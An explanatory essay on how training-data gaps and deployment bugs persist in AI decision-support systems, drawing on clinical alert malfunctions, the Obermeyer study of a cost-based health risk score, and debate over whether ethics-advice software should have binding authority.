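# How training-data gaps and deployment bugs become entrenched in an AI system's recommendations

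## How a recommendation is produced and where faults enter

A decision-support system is software that gives a person or an office a score, a classification or a recommendation about a case. Hospitals use these systems to estimate which patients will become seriously ill, courts to estimate which defendants will offend again, and welfare offices to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Some use a statistical model fitted to past cases, others use rules written by hand, and many combine the two.

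Like all software, AI systems that make recommendations have faults. Staff spot some within a day, and a programmer fixes them. Others last for years and produce the same wrong recommendation whenever the same type of case comes up. In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) call these lasting faults "entrenched".

In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals ran predictive AI (software that classifies people or gives them a risk score) inside their electronic health records, up from 66 percent in 2023 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). These figures come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered. Roughly nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness,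 and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments.

### From past cases to a recommendation

A hypothetical hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year and wants to know which are likely to return within 30 days, so that a nurse can visit them at home. Developers begin by collecting the records of past patients. For each patient, they note features, such as age, diagnosis, earlier admissions and whether the patient lives alone, and a label, which here is whether the patient returned within 30 days.

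The label in this example is a plain fact, but labels are often stand-ins for something harder to measure. Arrests may stand in for crimes, for instance, and painkillers prescribed for pain (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*).

A learning algorithm then searches for the rule f that best fits the labelled cases, which is the one that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y) over those cases. Here x is a patient's features, y is the label, and J is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. A type of patient missing from the training cases adds nothing to this average, so the fitting does not penalize a rule for being wrong about that type.

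Developers hold back part of the labelled data and test the finished rule on it. This is internal validation if the held-back cases come from the same population as the training cases. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting where someone might actually use the model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) set out this distinction in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. It matters a good deal here because a test set drawn from the same records as the training data has the same gaps.

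Rules written by hand skip the training step. For example, a group of doctors might decide that the system should issue a reminder for any patient who has coronary artery disease but no prescription for a beta-blocker, a common heart drug. Once a rule exists, it follows the same path whether it was written by hand or learned from data.

Programmers turn the rule into software and connect it to the hospital's records, so that "age" in the rule finds the right field in the database. If a model produces probabilities, somebody also has to choose a decision threshold, the probability at which a case starts to count as high risk. The invented hospital chooses 20 percent. Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors argue that this is a medical choice because it depends on which mistake does more harm. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Many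 clinicians use it with a threshold of 10 percent, which means they accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for every one on a woman who has cancer.

Once the system is in use, a ward clerk enters a new patient's details, and the system displays a score of 12 percent with the words "no home visit". A nurse then follows the recommendation or departs from it. People tend to accept such outputs without checking them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. After the patient goes home, the hospital's records will show any return to that hospital but may not show a visit to a different one.

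After some years the developers may refit the rule on whichever outcomes were recorded. By then the system has influenced those outcomes, since a patient who got a visit may have stayed well because of it. Suresh and Guttag call the whole process cyclic for this reason.

The people involved in producing a recommendation often work for different employers. Chang and colleagues report that four in five American hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their record system. A nurse puzzled by a score may have no way to reach the engineer who could explain it. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 79 percent evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch, but only 58 percent did so for all or most of their models.

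### Accuracy, calibration and retraining

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match the known outcome or the correct answer. Calibration is how closely estimated risks match the rates at which events occur. In a well-calibrated system, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent go on to have the event. Retraining means fitting the rule again on newer or more complete data.

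A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two heart-disease risk models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. Both were almost equally good at giving higher scores to the people who later fell ill, but NICE Framingham consistently overestimated the risks. At the usual threshold of 20 percent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

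A test of ranking alone would miss even a gross coding mistake. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The patients would stay in the same order, so the model's ranking score would not change, but women almost certain to have cancer would fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

### Three kinds of fault

A training-data gap is a type of case that is missing from, or too rare in, the data behind a rule. Suppose that until last year the invented hospital sent all its dialysis patients to a clinic across town, so the training records contain none of them. It then opens its own dialysis ward. The system scores the new patients like other patients of the same age and diagnosis, estimates a 12 percent risk for people whose real risk is 35 percent, and recommends no visit. Rarity can have a similar effect. Suresh and Guttag point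 out that a group making up 5 percent of the population may get less reliable predictions even when the sample mirrors the population exactly, because there are so few examples to fit.

A deployment bug is an error in turning a model or rule into working software, or in connecting that software to an organisation's records. Suppose the hospital's rule raises the risk score of patients who live alone. An update to the record system moves this information to a new field, but the software still checks the old one, which is now empty, and reads the blank as "no". Every patient who lives alone now scores too low, although the rule itself has not changed since it was tested.

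*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a mundane bug in which reminders to prescribe beta-blockers failed to appear for some heart patients. These patients used eye drops containing a beta-blocker, and the software counted the drops as the heart drug. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) sorted 68 faulty alerts from 14 American sites by cause. The most frequent causes were mistakes in conceiving a rule, mistakes in building it, and the arrival of new codes or terms.

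An input error is a wrong value entered or stored for a particular case. If the clerk types 38 instead of 83 for a woman's age, her score drops from 31 percent to 9 percent.

The nurse cannot tell these faults apart from the score alone, because a low score for a frail patient looks the same whether the training data lacked such patients, a link to the records broke, or someone made a typing error. A remedy for one fault does not fix another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many smiling women, and it improves after she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that underrates female job applicants. He also collects more data, but it doesn't help because his labels are ratings by people who underrated women themselves.

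### When a fault is entrenched

A fault is entrenched when it persists in routine use, repeats across cases, and produces results that users are unlikely to see as wrong. All three conditions must hold, and each can hold without the others.

A coding error for patients over the age of 110 might persist in the software for a decade but affect only one patient and be obvious to the nurse on duty. A Friday evening update that classes every newborn as a heavy smoker repeats the error forty times over the weekend, but a programmer reverses it on Monday after the midwives complain. The clerk's entry of 38 for 83 may never be noticed, but it affects one woman once, unless the wrong age stays in her record and is used again at her next admission.

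Actual cases are often mixed. One of the nine malfunctions in the 2022 series by Wright and colleagues was an alert to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The alert also appeared for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops, very little of which enters the blood. It persisted and repeated, but doctors knew it was wrong. One of them overrode it with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and comments like that led to the repair.

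Another malfunction in the series kept a reminder from appearing. The reminder was about smokers who were taking nothing to help them quit, and it left out those who used a certain nasal spray for dry eyes because the spray has the same active ingredient as a stop-smoking pill. Users had nothing to object to because they never saw the reminder, and one of the researchers found the fault after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray. User comments exposed three of the nine malfunctions, and all three involved alerts that appeared when they should not have.

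The number of unnoticed faults is hard to know. User reports were the main way the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection were discovered, but the collection cannot include malfunctions that nobody has found. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues surveyed chief medical informatics officers and found that nearly all health systems had experienced malfunctions, most of them within the previous twelve months. They concluded that the underlying weaknesses often go undetected. *Biases in AI* (2025), a review of the ethics of health software, likewise describes biases as often hidden until a system has been in use for a long time.

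### What makes a wrong recommendation a moral matter

Many wrong recommendations harm nobody. If the software expects a patient to leave on Thursday and she leaves on Friday, the kitchen is one lunch short. A wrong recommendation becomes morally problematic when acting on it overrides somebody's refusal, denies them care they need, restricts their liberty, or treats them differently from a person whose case is alike in every relevant way. A patient forced to take medicine she refused with a clear head, the dialysis patients who get no visit, and a prisoner kept in custody because of a faulty risk score each have a complaint against the institution that acted.

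A system can also work as designed and still treat similar cases differently. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, describes a study of software that helps American health systems decide who gets extra care, and that has affected roughly a hundred million people. Its makers used health spending as their measure of sickness. The scores may have predicted spending quite well, but society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rated black patients as lower risk at the same level of illness. Removing this distortion would more than double the number of black patients who receive extra help.

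### Counting wrong recommendations

A simple product gives the scale of an entrenched error:

wrong recommendations = cases per year × share affected × years in use

With 10,000 cases a year, 1 percent of them affected and 7 years in use, that makes 10,000 × 0.01 × 7 = 700.

The share affected includes only cases in which the fault changes the recommendation. Suppose 15 percent of the hypothetical hospital's patients live alone, and the broken field moves one in fifteen of them from above the threshold to below it. The share affected is then 1 percent of all patients. The other patients who live alone get a slightly wrong score but the same recommendation. The share also excludes bad outcomes that follow a correct score. If 10 of 100 patients with a correct score of 10 percent come back, the system has worked as intended, even though those ten could have used a visit.

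Because the broken field affects only one percent of cases, it can lower the system's accuracy by one percentage point at most, and a manager who saw accuracy slip from 85 to 84 percent would probably think nothing of it. Noticing the fault sooner reduces the number of years it lasts. If somebody had noticed it after a month, the count would have been about 8. The formula assumes that caseload and share stay constant, and it leaves out severity, so 700 missed phone calls count the same as 700 forced injections. It also counts all faulty recommendations, including some that a sensible nurse will have ignored.

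Writers disagree about why one fault lasts a month and another seven years. Byrnes and Robinson argue that errors are likely to become entrenched once an institution treats a system's advice as binding, because people can then no longer recognise bad recommendations as bad. Mullainathan, an economist, holds that discrimination by software can be "more readily discovered and more easily fixed" than discrimination by people. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, concludes from 71 American court dockets that such errors are a systemic governance problem that repairing the software afterwards will not solve.

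## The argument that binding authority entrenches errors

Byrnes and Robinson write about decision-support software that advises doctors and nurses on ethical questions. Many large hospitals have clinical ethicists to give this advice. Staff call one when their duties to a patient conflict. For example, a woman with advanced dementia has cancer, and chemotherapy might give her a little more time but make that time worse. She cannot decide for herself, so the team has to, and the ethicist helps them weigh the benefit against the harm.

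Software would be cheaper, and Byrnes and Robinson expect it to tempt administrators of rural and underfunded hospitals in particular. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, likewise thinks small hospitals without a full-time ethicist are the most likely buyers. He adds that current tools are supposed to aid decisions rather than settle them.

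### Programs trained on ethicists' verdicts

MedEthEx, an early program of this type, dealt only with whether staff should accept or challenge a mentally competent patient's refusal of a treatment that would help. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) needed only four training cases to get a rule that covered all 18 possible cases.

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the approach to other dilemmas. An ethicist scores two possible actions on duties such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy, and says which action is better. The program takes the difference between the two scores on each duty and searches for minimum differences that identify the better action in every training case. One clause it produced for driver-assistance software amounts to "prefer the action that scores at least one point higher on preventing a collision".

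Five ethicists then answered 28 questions each, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) agreed with the program. That figure is somewhat inflated, because 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 percent. The most contested topic was whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

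Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD, a program with a wider range, and describe it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). Its twenty inputs per case include how much the treatment is likely to lengthen or improve the patient's life, what harm it might do, whether the patient is of age and able to decide, and how well a relative knows the patient's wishes.

The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the principle of autonomy. Each link between nodes has a weight. At every step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by the weights of the links, and an S-shaped curve turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

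new value of node j = S(w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + …)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the current values of the nodes that feed into node j, the w's are the weights, and S is the curve. The steps repeat until the values settle. The value of the last node is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). Meier and colleagues counted 0.5 or higher as approval.

The researchers found the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' verdicts, combines them, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. The verdicts came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a book suggested no solution, the team's own ethicists supplied the one that a hospital ethics committee would most likely reach. The researchers also added copies of the cases with one detail changed. METHAD agreed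 with the verdicts in 92 percent of the training cases and 75 percent of the held-back cases.

Agreement varied a good deal by type of case. METHAD matched the verdict only 27 percent of the time on held-back mental health cases, but just three of the 69 cases concerned mental health, too few for a reliable figure. An earlier version also went wrong on competent patients who refuse a very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its scores for treating these patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many of the training cases, a large medical benefit coincided with a verdict to treat, and the program's scores did not reflect that a patient's wishes can outweigh that benefit. The team added cases in which autonomy was decisive. In the final tests, refusals were METHAD's best category, with 92 percent agreement on held-back cases.

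Training-data gaps do occur in these programs, and developers can repair them. Meier and colleagues found this one because they had an ethicist's verdict to compare with each output. A nurse consults the program because she has no such verdict, so she cannot make the same comparison.

There is no record of such an error in a working hospital. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) report in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* that MedEthEx never got past testing, and Meier told Relias Media that the team had not set out to make a product for clinical use. Byrnes and Robinson are forecasting such errors to warn hospitals before the programs are ready.

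### The patient who refused his HIV drugs

Their main example comes from a case one of them handled as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old had been HIV positive since birth and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life. During a hospital stay for something that wasn't serious, the routine of medical procedures became too much for him and he began refusing the drugs. He was a minor, but after years of treatment he clearly understood his situation. His refusal distressed the nurses, and the thought of forcing him troubled them just as much.

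The ethicist agreed with them that force is sometimes right, especially when one dose will save a life. But this patient would have had to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could do him lasting good only if he cooperated. Once the team saw this difference, they could explain to his family and their colleagues what they thought should happen and why.

Suppose the nurses had consulted a program instead, and it had recommended honouring the refusal. They could have inferred that autonomy outweighed health in this case, but not why. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying the winners scored more points. Displaying a program's weights, or the rule it applied, still does not explain why one consideration should count for more than another.

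This may be too hard on the older programs. Anderson and Anderson's software links each clause of a principle to the cases behind it, so a user can look up the precedents. Byrnes and Robinson describe comparing a hard case with clearer ones as part of an ethicist's work, and a good precedent gives staff at least part of a reason. But precedents help only if the program records the feature that matters. Meier and colleagues describe no input for how often staff would have to use force. A nurse could perhaps enter this as a loss of quality of life, but then the general score would not show the point that decided the HIV case.

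### The dilemma and its corollary

What should staff do when they doubt the program's advice? Byrnes and Robinson think that a hospital has two choices and that both are bad. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Either staff are free to disregard the program's recommendations, or they must follow them.
2. Staff consult the program because they are unsure what to do, and its recommendation gives them no better understanding of the case.
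3. If they are free to disregard it, they will follow it only when it agrees with what they were already inclined to do. It then adds little.
4. Even after training, the program will sometimes be wrong.
5. If staff must follow it, nothing prevents them from carrying out a wrong recommendation.
6. So the program either adds little or leaves patients without a safeguard.

They illustrate premise 5 with the same patient. This time the hospital has told its staff to treat recommendations as directives, and the program recommends forcing the drugs on him twice a day. The staff doubt that this is right, but they have to comply whatever caused the bad recommendation. Byrnes and Robinson suggest three possible causes: the training data lacked cases like his, the program has a minor error of the sort that appears when a new system goes into use, or somebody made a typo when entering the details.

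They add that once this has become standard practice, it is "highly unlikely that bad recommendations will be identified as such". In a parenthesis, they claim that if the program has a small bug or its training data have a large gap, the fault has a "significant likelihood of becoming entrenched", and staff will go on carrying out morally problematic recommendations.

That parenthesis omits typos, although they were among the three possible causes listed a few sentences earlier. Byrnes and Robinson do not comment on the omission, but a likely reason is that a typo affects only the patient whose details contain it, while a bug or a training-data gap affects every similar patient.

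Byrnes and Robinson argue that a hospital that pays an ethicist to check the program's recommendations has no need of the program, because checking a recommendation means reviewing the case. That holds if the ethicist checks every case, but it is less convincing for a hospital that pays a visiting ethicist to review one case in ten.

They also distinguish their worry from the familiar question of whom to blame when software gives bad advice. Blame depends partly on who had the power to prevent the outcome, and the more authority a hospital gives the program, the less power its staff have to contradict it.

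### Can software give reasons?

Premise 2 depends on the program not stating its reasons, and Byrnes and Robinson consider an obvious objection. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain things on request, so a hospital could get a verdict from an ethics program and then ask a chatbot to explain why it is right.

They reply with the story of an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf before he goes home. He can't tell the patient that, so he searches the web for reasons doctors perform caesareans and gives her one. It may be a respectable reason, but it isn't why he recommended the operation. A chatbot's account of another program's verdict would be the same kind of rationalization.

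The reply works if the family wants to know where the recommendation came from, but less well if the nurses want to know whether to follow it. The nurses need reasons they can check against the patient, and they can check a borrowed reason as well as a sincere one. If the obstetrician says that the baby is in distress and the midwife can see that it is not, his motive hardly matters. But a well-written rationalization could persuade people to accept a wrong recommendation.

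Since Byrnes and Robinson published their paper online in December 2024, several teams have published tests of chatbots that give a verdict and reasons together. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares advice from GPT-4 with the columnist's own advice on twenty dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. GPT-4 was given one of his replies as a model of style. The 187 participants, who included 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, did not know which advice was which. They rated the two about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that a language model can produce reasons people find helpful. But useful advice can still be wrong, and the dilemmas in a newspaper column are quite different from the decision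 to force drugs on a teenager.

Results on medical cases are less encouraging. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to three models from 2024 and to five physicians. The models agreed with the physicians' majority on 27, 26 and 22 cases, while random guessing would be expected to match it on 22. Agreement rose to between 38 and 40 cases after the researchers reworked their prompts. They did this on the same 44 cases until the results stopped improving, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

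One of their cases involves a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow, whose teacher has brought her to hospital. She needs surgery, though not urgently. Google's Gemini 1.5 approved the operation because it was in her best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question, and ChatGPT changed it to whether the surgeon had the necessary consent. Gemini answered no, because her parents had to agree. ChatGPT improved the question only because it was asked to, and a busy surgeon might have acted on the first answer. Still, because that answer included reasons rather than a bare "yes", a nurse reading it could have noticed that it did not mention the parents.

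For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave sixty short dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models disagreed on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In two of seven cases the researchers examined in which every model said no, the models' main reasons differed materially. A hospital's choice of supplier could therefore change both the advice it receives and the reasons given for it.

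Byrnes and Robinson are right that a plausible explanation of a verdict may not describe what caused it. But premise 2 holds only if the advice also leaves staff with no better understanding of the case, and for current chatbots this is often false.

### Between ignoring advice and obeying it

Byrnes and Robinson discuss a second objection, that human ethicists face the same dilemma. Staff are free to ignore an ethicist too, but hospitals still find ethicists worth consulting.

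They reply that an ethicist gives reasons, and someone who wants to disregard those reasons feels some pressure to answer them. The ethicist can then clear up a misunderstanding or raise a new point. A program's verdict also depends on what the clinician typed in, and the clinician knows far more about the patient than the form has room for, so the clinician always has an excuse to discount the result. An ethicist can ask about whatever is missing, and by the end of the conversation the two share the decision.

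This account explains well why ethicists are useful, but it weakens premise 1. An ethicist's advice falls between an order and something that staff can comfortably ignore. It is still unclear whether software's advice can have the same status.

An organization can let staff depart from a recommendation if they write down why, as Dutch probation officers may do with their risk assessment tool. The pressure then comes from a rule instead of a conversation. Written reasons also leave a record that can help correct errors. Comments from doctors who overrode the cyclosporine alert led to its repair. Meier and colleagues would presumably welcome such a rule, because they call it essential that people can override or appeal a program's decisions.

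How well this works depends on how much of a burden it is for staff to depart from a recommendation. In this argument, a recommendation has binding authority if staff must follow it or if departing from it burdens them. Typing one sentence is a very small burden for a nurse. If each departure requires a two-page form and a meeting with the head of department, most nurses will comply, and premise 5 will hold again regardless of the hospital's policy.

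Advice can also inform people without binding them. Suppose the team in the HIV case thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a panel of ethicists would favour forcing the drugs. The program recommends honouring the refusal, and the team knows that it matches ethicists' verdicts 75 percent of the time, whichever way those verdicts go. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the panel would favour force is now

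(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.33

The team now has grounds to change its mind, although the program gave no reasons and nobody had to obey it. If the team had started at 80 percent, it would now be at 57 percent and still lean towards force. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, because the people who ask for advice are undecided, and advice of known quality can move them.

The calculation assumes that the program does not share the team's mistakes and that the 75 percent applies to this type of case. In METHAD's tests the figure for mental health was 27 percent. A team that relied on the overall average in such a case would be trusting the program where its training data were thinnest. A team that changes its mind because of a percentage also has little to tell the family about why it did so.

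People's willingness to take such advice can change quickly. In a second experiment with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues found that 73 percent preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53 percent preferred the human's. This falls short of treating software as an authority, but it suggests that initial distrust will offer little protection.

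### Does authority hide errors?

Premise 5 is about stopping a wrong recommendation, but the corollary is about recognizing one, which a nurse can do even without the power to stop it. In Byrnes and Robinson's own example, the staff who must force the drugs on the patient are unconvinced that this is right, and they could obey and then complain afterward. The argument therefore needs a further premise to show that authority hides the error.

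Staff who have no say may gradually stop forming their own views, a psychological claim that experiments on reviewers can test. Or they may keep forming views but have nobody to report them to. In that case, the hospital could set up a complaints procedure without making the program's advice any less binding.

The corollary also requires that outcomes do not reveal the error, and in this respect ethics differs from much of medicine. If a program underestimates dialysis patients' risk of returning to hospital, more of them return than it predicted, and someone who examines the records can find the mistake. If a program wrongly recommends treating a patient by force, his blood tests may improve, but that does not show whether forcing him was right. Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers for their sixty dilemmas and note that ethical faults are harder to verify than factual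 ones.

Comparing several programs could substitute for checking outcomes, but it would miss any fault they share. The three models that Mugu and colleagues tested agreed with one another much more than with the physicians.

People outside the hospital's chain of command can also object when the program wrongly recommends overriding a refusal. A 17-year-old whom nurses hold down twice a day will object each time, and his family may call a lawyer. If the program instead wrongly recommends honouring a refusal, the patient gets what he asked for and has no reason to complain. If he later becomes ill, everyone may attribute it to his own choice. Byrnes and Robinson's corollary is more plausible for this second kind of error, which resembles the reminders that failed to appear without any doctor noticing.

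Even if the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that somebody recognizes and reports as wrong) is low, a common fault may not go unreported for long. Suppose the rate is 1 percent and each case is an independent chance to notice the fault. The probability that nobody has reported it after n wrong recommendations is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50 percent after 69 and 5 percent after 300. A heavily used risk score could produce 300 wrong recommendations in a few months, but an ethics program in a small hospital might produce five a year and take nearly fourteen years to reach 69. The chances are also not independent in practice, because whatever hides the fault in one case will often hide it in the next.

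The corollary therefore seems reasonable for the programs that Byrnes and Robinson discuss, which would handle few cases and rarely produce outcomes that clearly show whether their advice was right. They think these problems are harder to solve for ethical advice than for other uses of AI in healthcare, but they do not claim that every binding system will entrench its errors.

In their conclusion, they write that institutional inertia can also make a fault last, because established practices are hard to oppose or reconsider. The dangers will therefore be harder to remove once a program has been in use for a while. This can happen even when nobody is fooled. A hospital could know that its program handles refusals badly and still keep it for years because it is under contract and nobody wants to retrain the staff. It can also happen without binding authority, since a program that staff may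 freely ignore can be just as tedious to replace.

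## The reply that software errors are easier to find and fix than human ones

Replacing a program can be tedious, but correcting one may take only an afternoon. Once someone changes the rule, every office that uses it can have the corrected version the same week. No hospital can change its doctors' habits that quickly. Mullainathan made this argument in 2019, five years before Byrnes and Robinson published theirs. He was writing about racial discrimination, but much of his argument applies to any repeated error.

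Mullainathan compares two studies he worked on. In the earlier one, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which carried a distinctively black name. They faxed each résumé, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call, which took months. Résumés with white names got 50 percent more callbacks. The result showed discrimination on average but couldn't show which firms discriminated, and Mullainathan doubts that training changes people's attitudes much. The later study examined the health software that used spending to measure sickness. The researchers already had the scores, and he describes the work as technical and rote.

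### Testing a rule and testing a person

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) points out that a predictive rule gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. This makes it easy to test. To learn whether living alone affects a particular patient's score, a tester only has to run the software twice, changing that one field between runs.

Now take a clerk who approves 50 percent of applications from one group and 40 percent of otherwise identical applications from another. Her decisions vary anyway, so one pair of files proves nothing. With the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference), the number of files needed from each group is

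n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

She would have to judge 770 files without guessing what the test was about.

Human decisions can be inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research showing that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly loses. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

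Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such scatter "noise". Two of them tested an insurance company by giving its staff identical cases. Strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters' prices and 43 percent between claims adjusters' payouts. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organizations have evidence of the problem but prefer not to look, partly because it makes people look bad.

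Developers also have to specify which outcome their software should predict and from which data, while an employer may never have put into words what a good applicant is. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that this specificity gives investigators more ways to probe a decision, if the law lets them.

Consistency makes an error easier to prove once somebody suspects it, but it also removes one reason for suspicion. Ten nurses with different habits will not all make the same mistake about dialysis patients, and their disagreement may lead somebody to ask who is right. If all ten read the same score, they have no such disagreement to prompt the question.

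The argument that software errors are easier to find and fix applies less neatly to chatbots, because they usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. But a tester can still give a chatbot the same case a thousand times overnight, which would be impractical with a human ethicist.

### A health score that predicted cost

The health study appeared in October 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. It concerned a large academic hospital with a programme that gives patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and more attention from dedicated nurses. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 percent. For patients below that cutoff but above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

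The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's health in the following year. At the score where automatic selection began, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

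The software did not use race as an input. It accurately predicted the next year's medical spending. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so predicted spending understated how ill black patients were relative to white patients. The fault was the choice of spending as the label, which is neither a training-data gap nor a deployment bug.

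To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table gives the results for patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

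| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the black share of the group. The new group accounted for somewhat less of the spending, which matters only if the main aim is to save money.

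The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried an easy fix, using a label that combined health with cost and leaving the rest of the model alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

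The doctors had done much less to correct the error. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, close enough that the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors were not wholly responsible. Still, they were free to recommend sicker patients and the error persisted, so errors in a recommendation can evidently last even when it isn't binding.

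### What happened to the score

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that made the product, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use more than cost to select patients, Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, New York's financial and health regulators wrote that the company must show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Mullainathan and his colleagues offered health systems free help building an unbiased replacement, and he reports that many accepted.

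In February 2024, Obermeyer told the US Senate's finance committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he added that many developers still presented predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not say whether Optum's product was among them. More than four years after a famous study had shown both the fault and a remedy, much of the industry had apparently not applied the remedy, which suggests that the obstacle by then was institutional.

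### Errors that people preserve

Byrnes and Robinson do not consider how long a bad practice lasts in a hospital without an ethics program, and many bad medical practices have lasted for decades.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identifies 396 "medical reversals", practices in use that turn out to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. The review covered 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017. The reversals made up 13 percent of all the trials, but 24 percent of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The rest tested new practices. For cancer, *The frequency of medical reversals* lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 percent. Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, so the share for medicine as a whole is probably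 lower.

Doctors began prescribing hormones to women after menopause in the 1940s, hoping to delay diseases of old age. In the 1970s, studies linked the treatment to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added another hormone to reduce that risk. By the 1990s, hormone treatments were the most commonly prescribed medicines. Researchers then compared the treatments with a placebo in a large American trial and concluded that they should not be used to prevent chronic disease.

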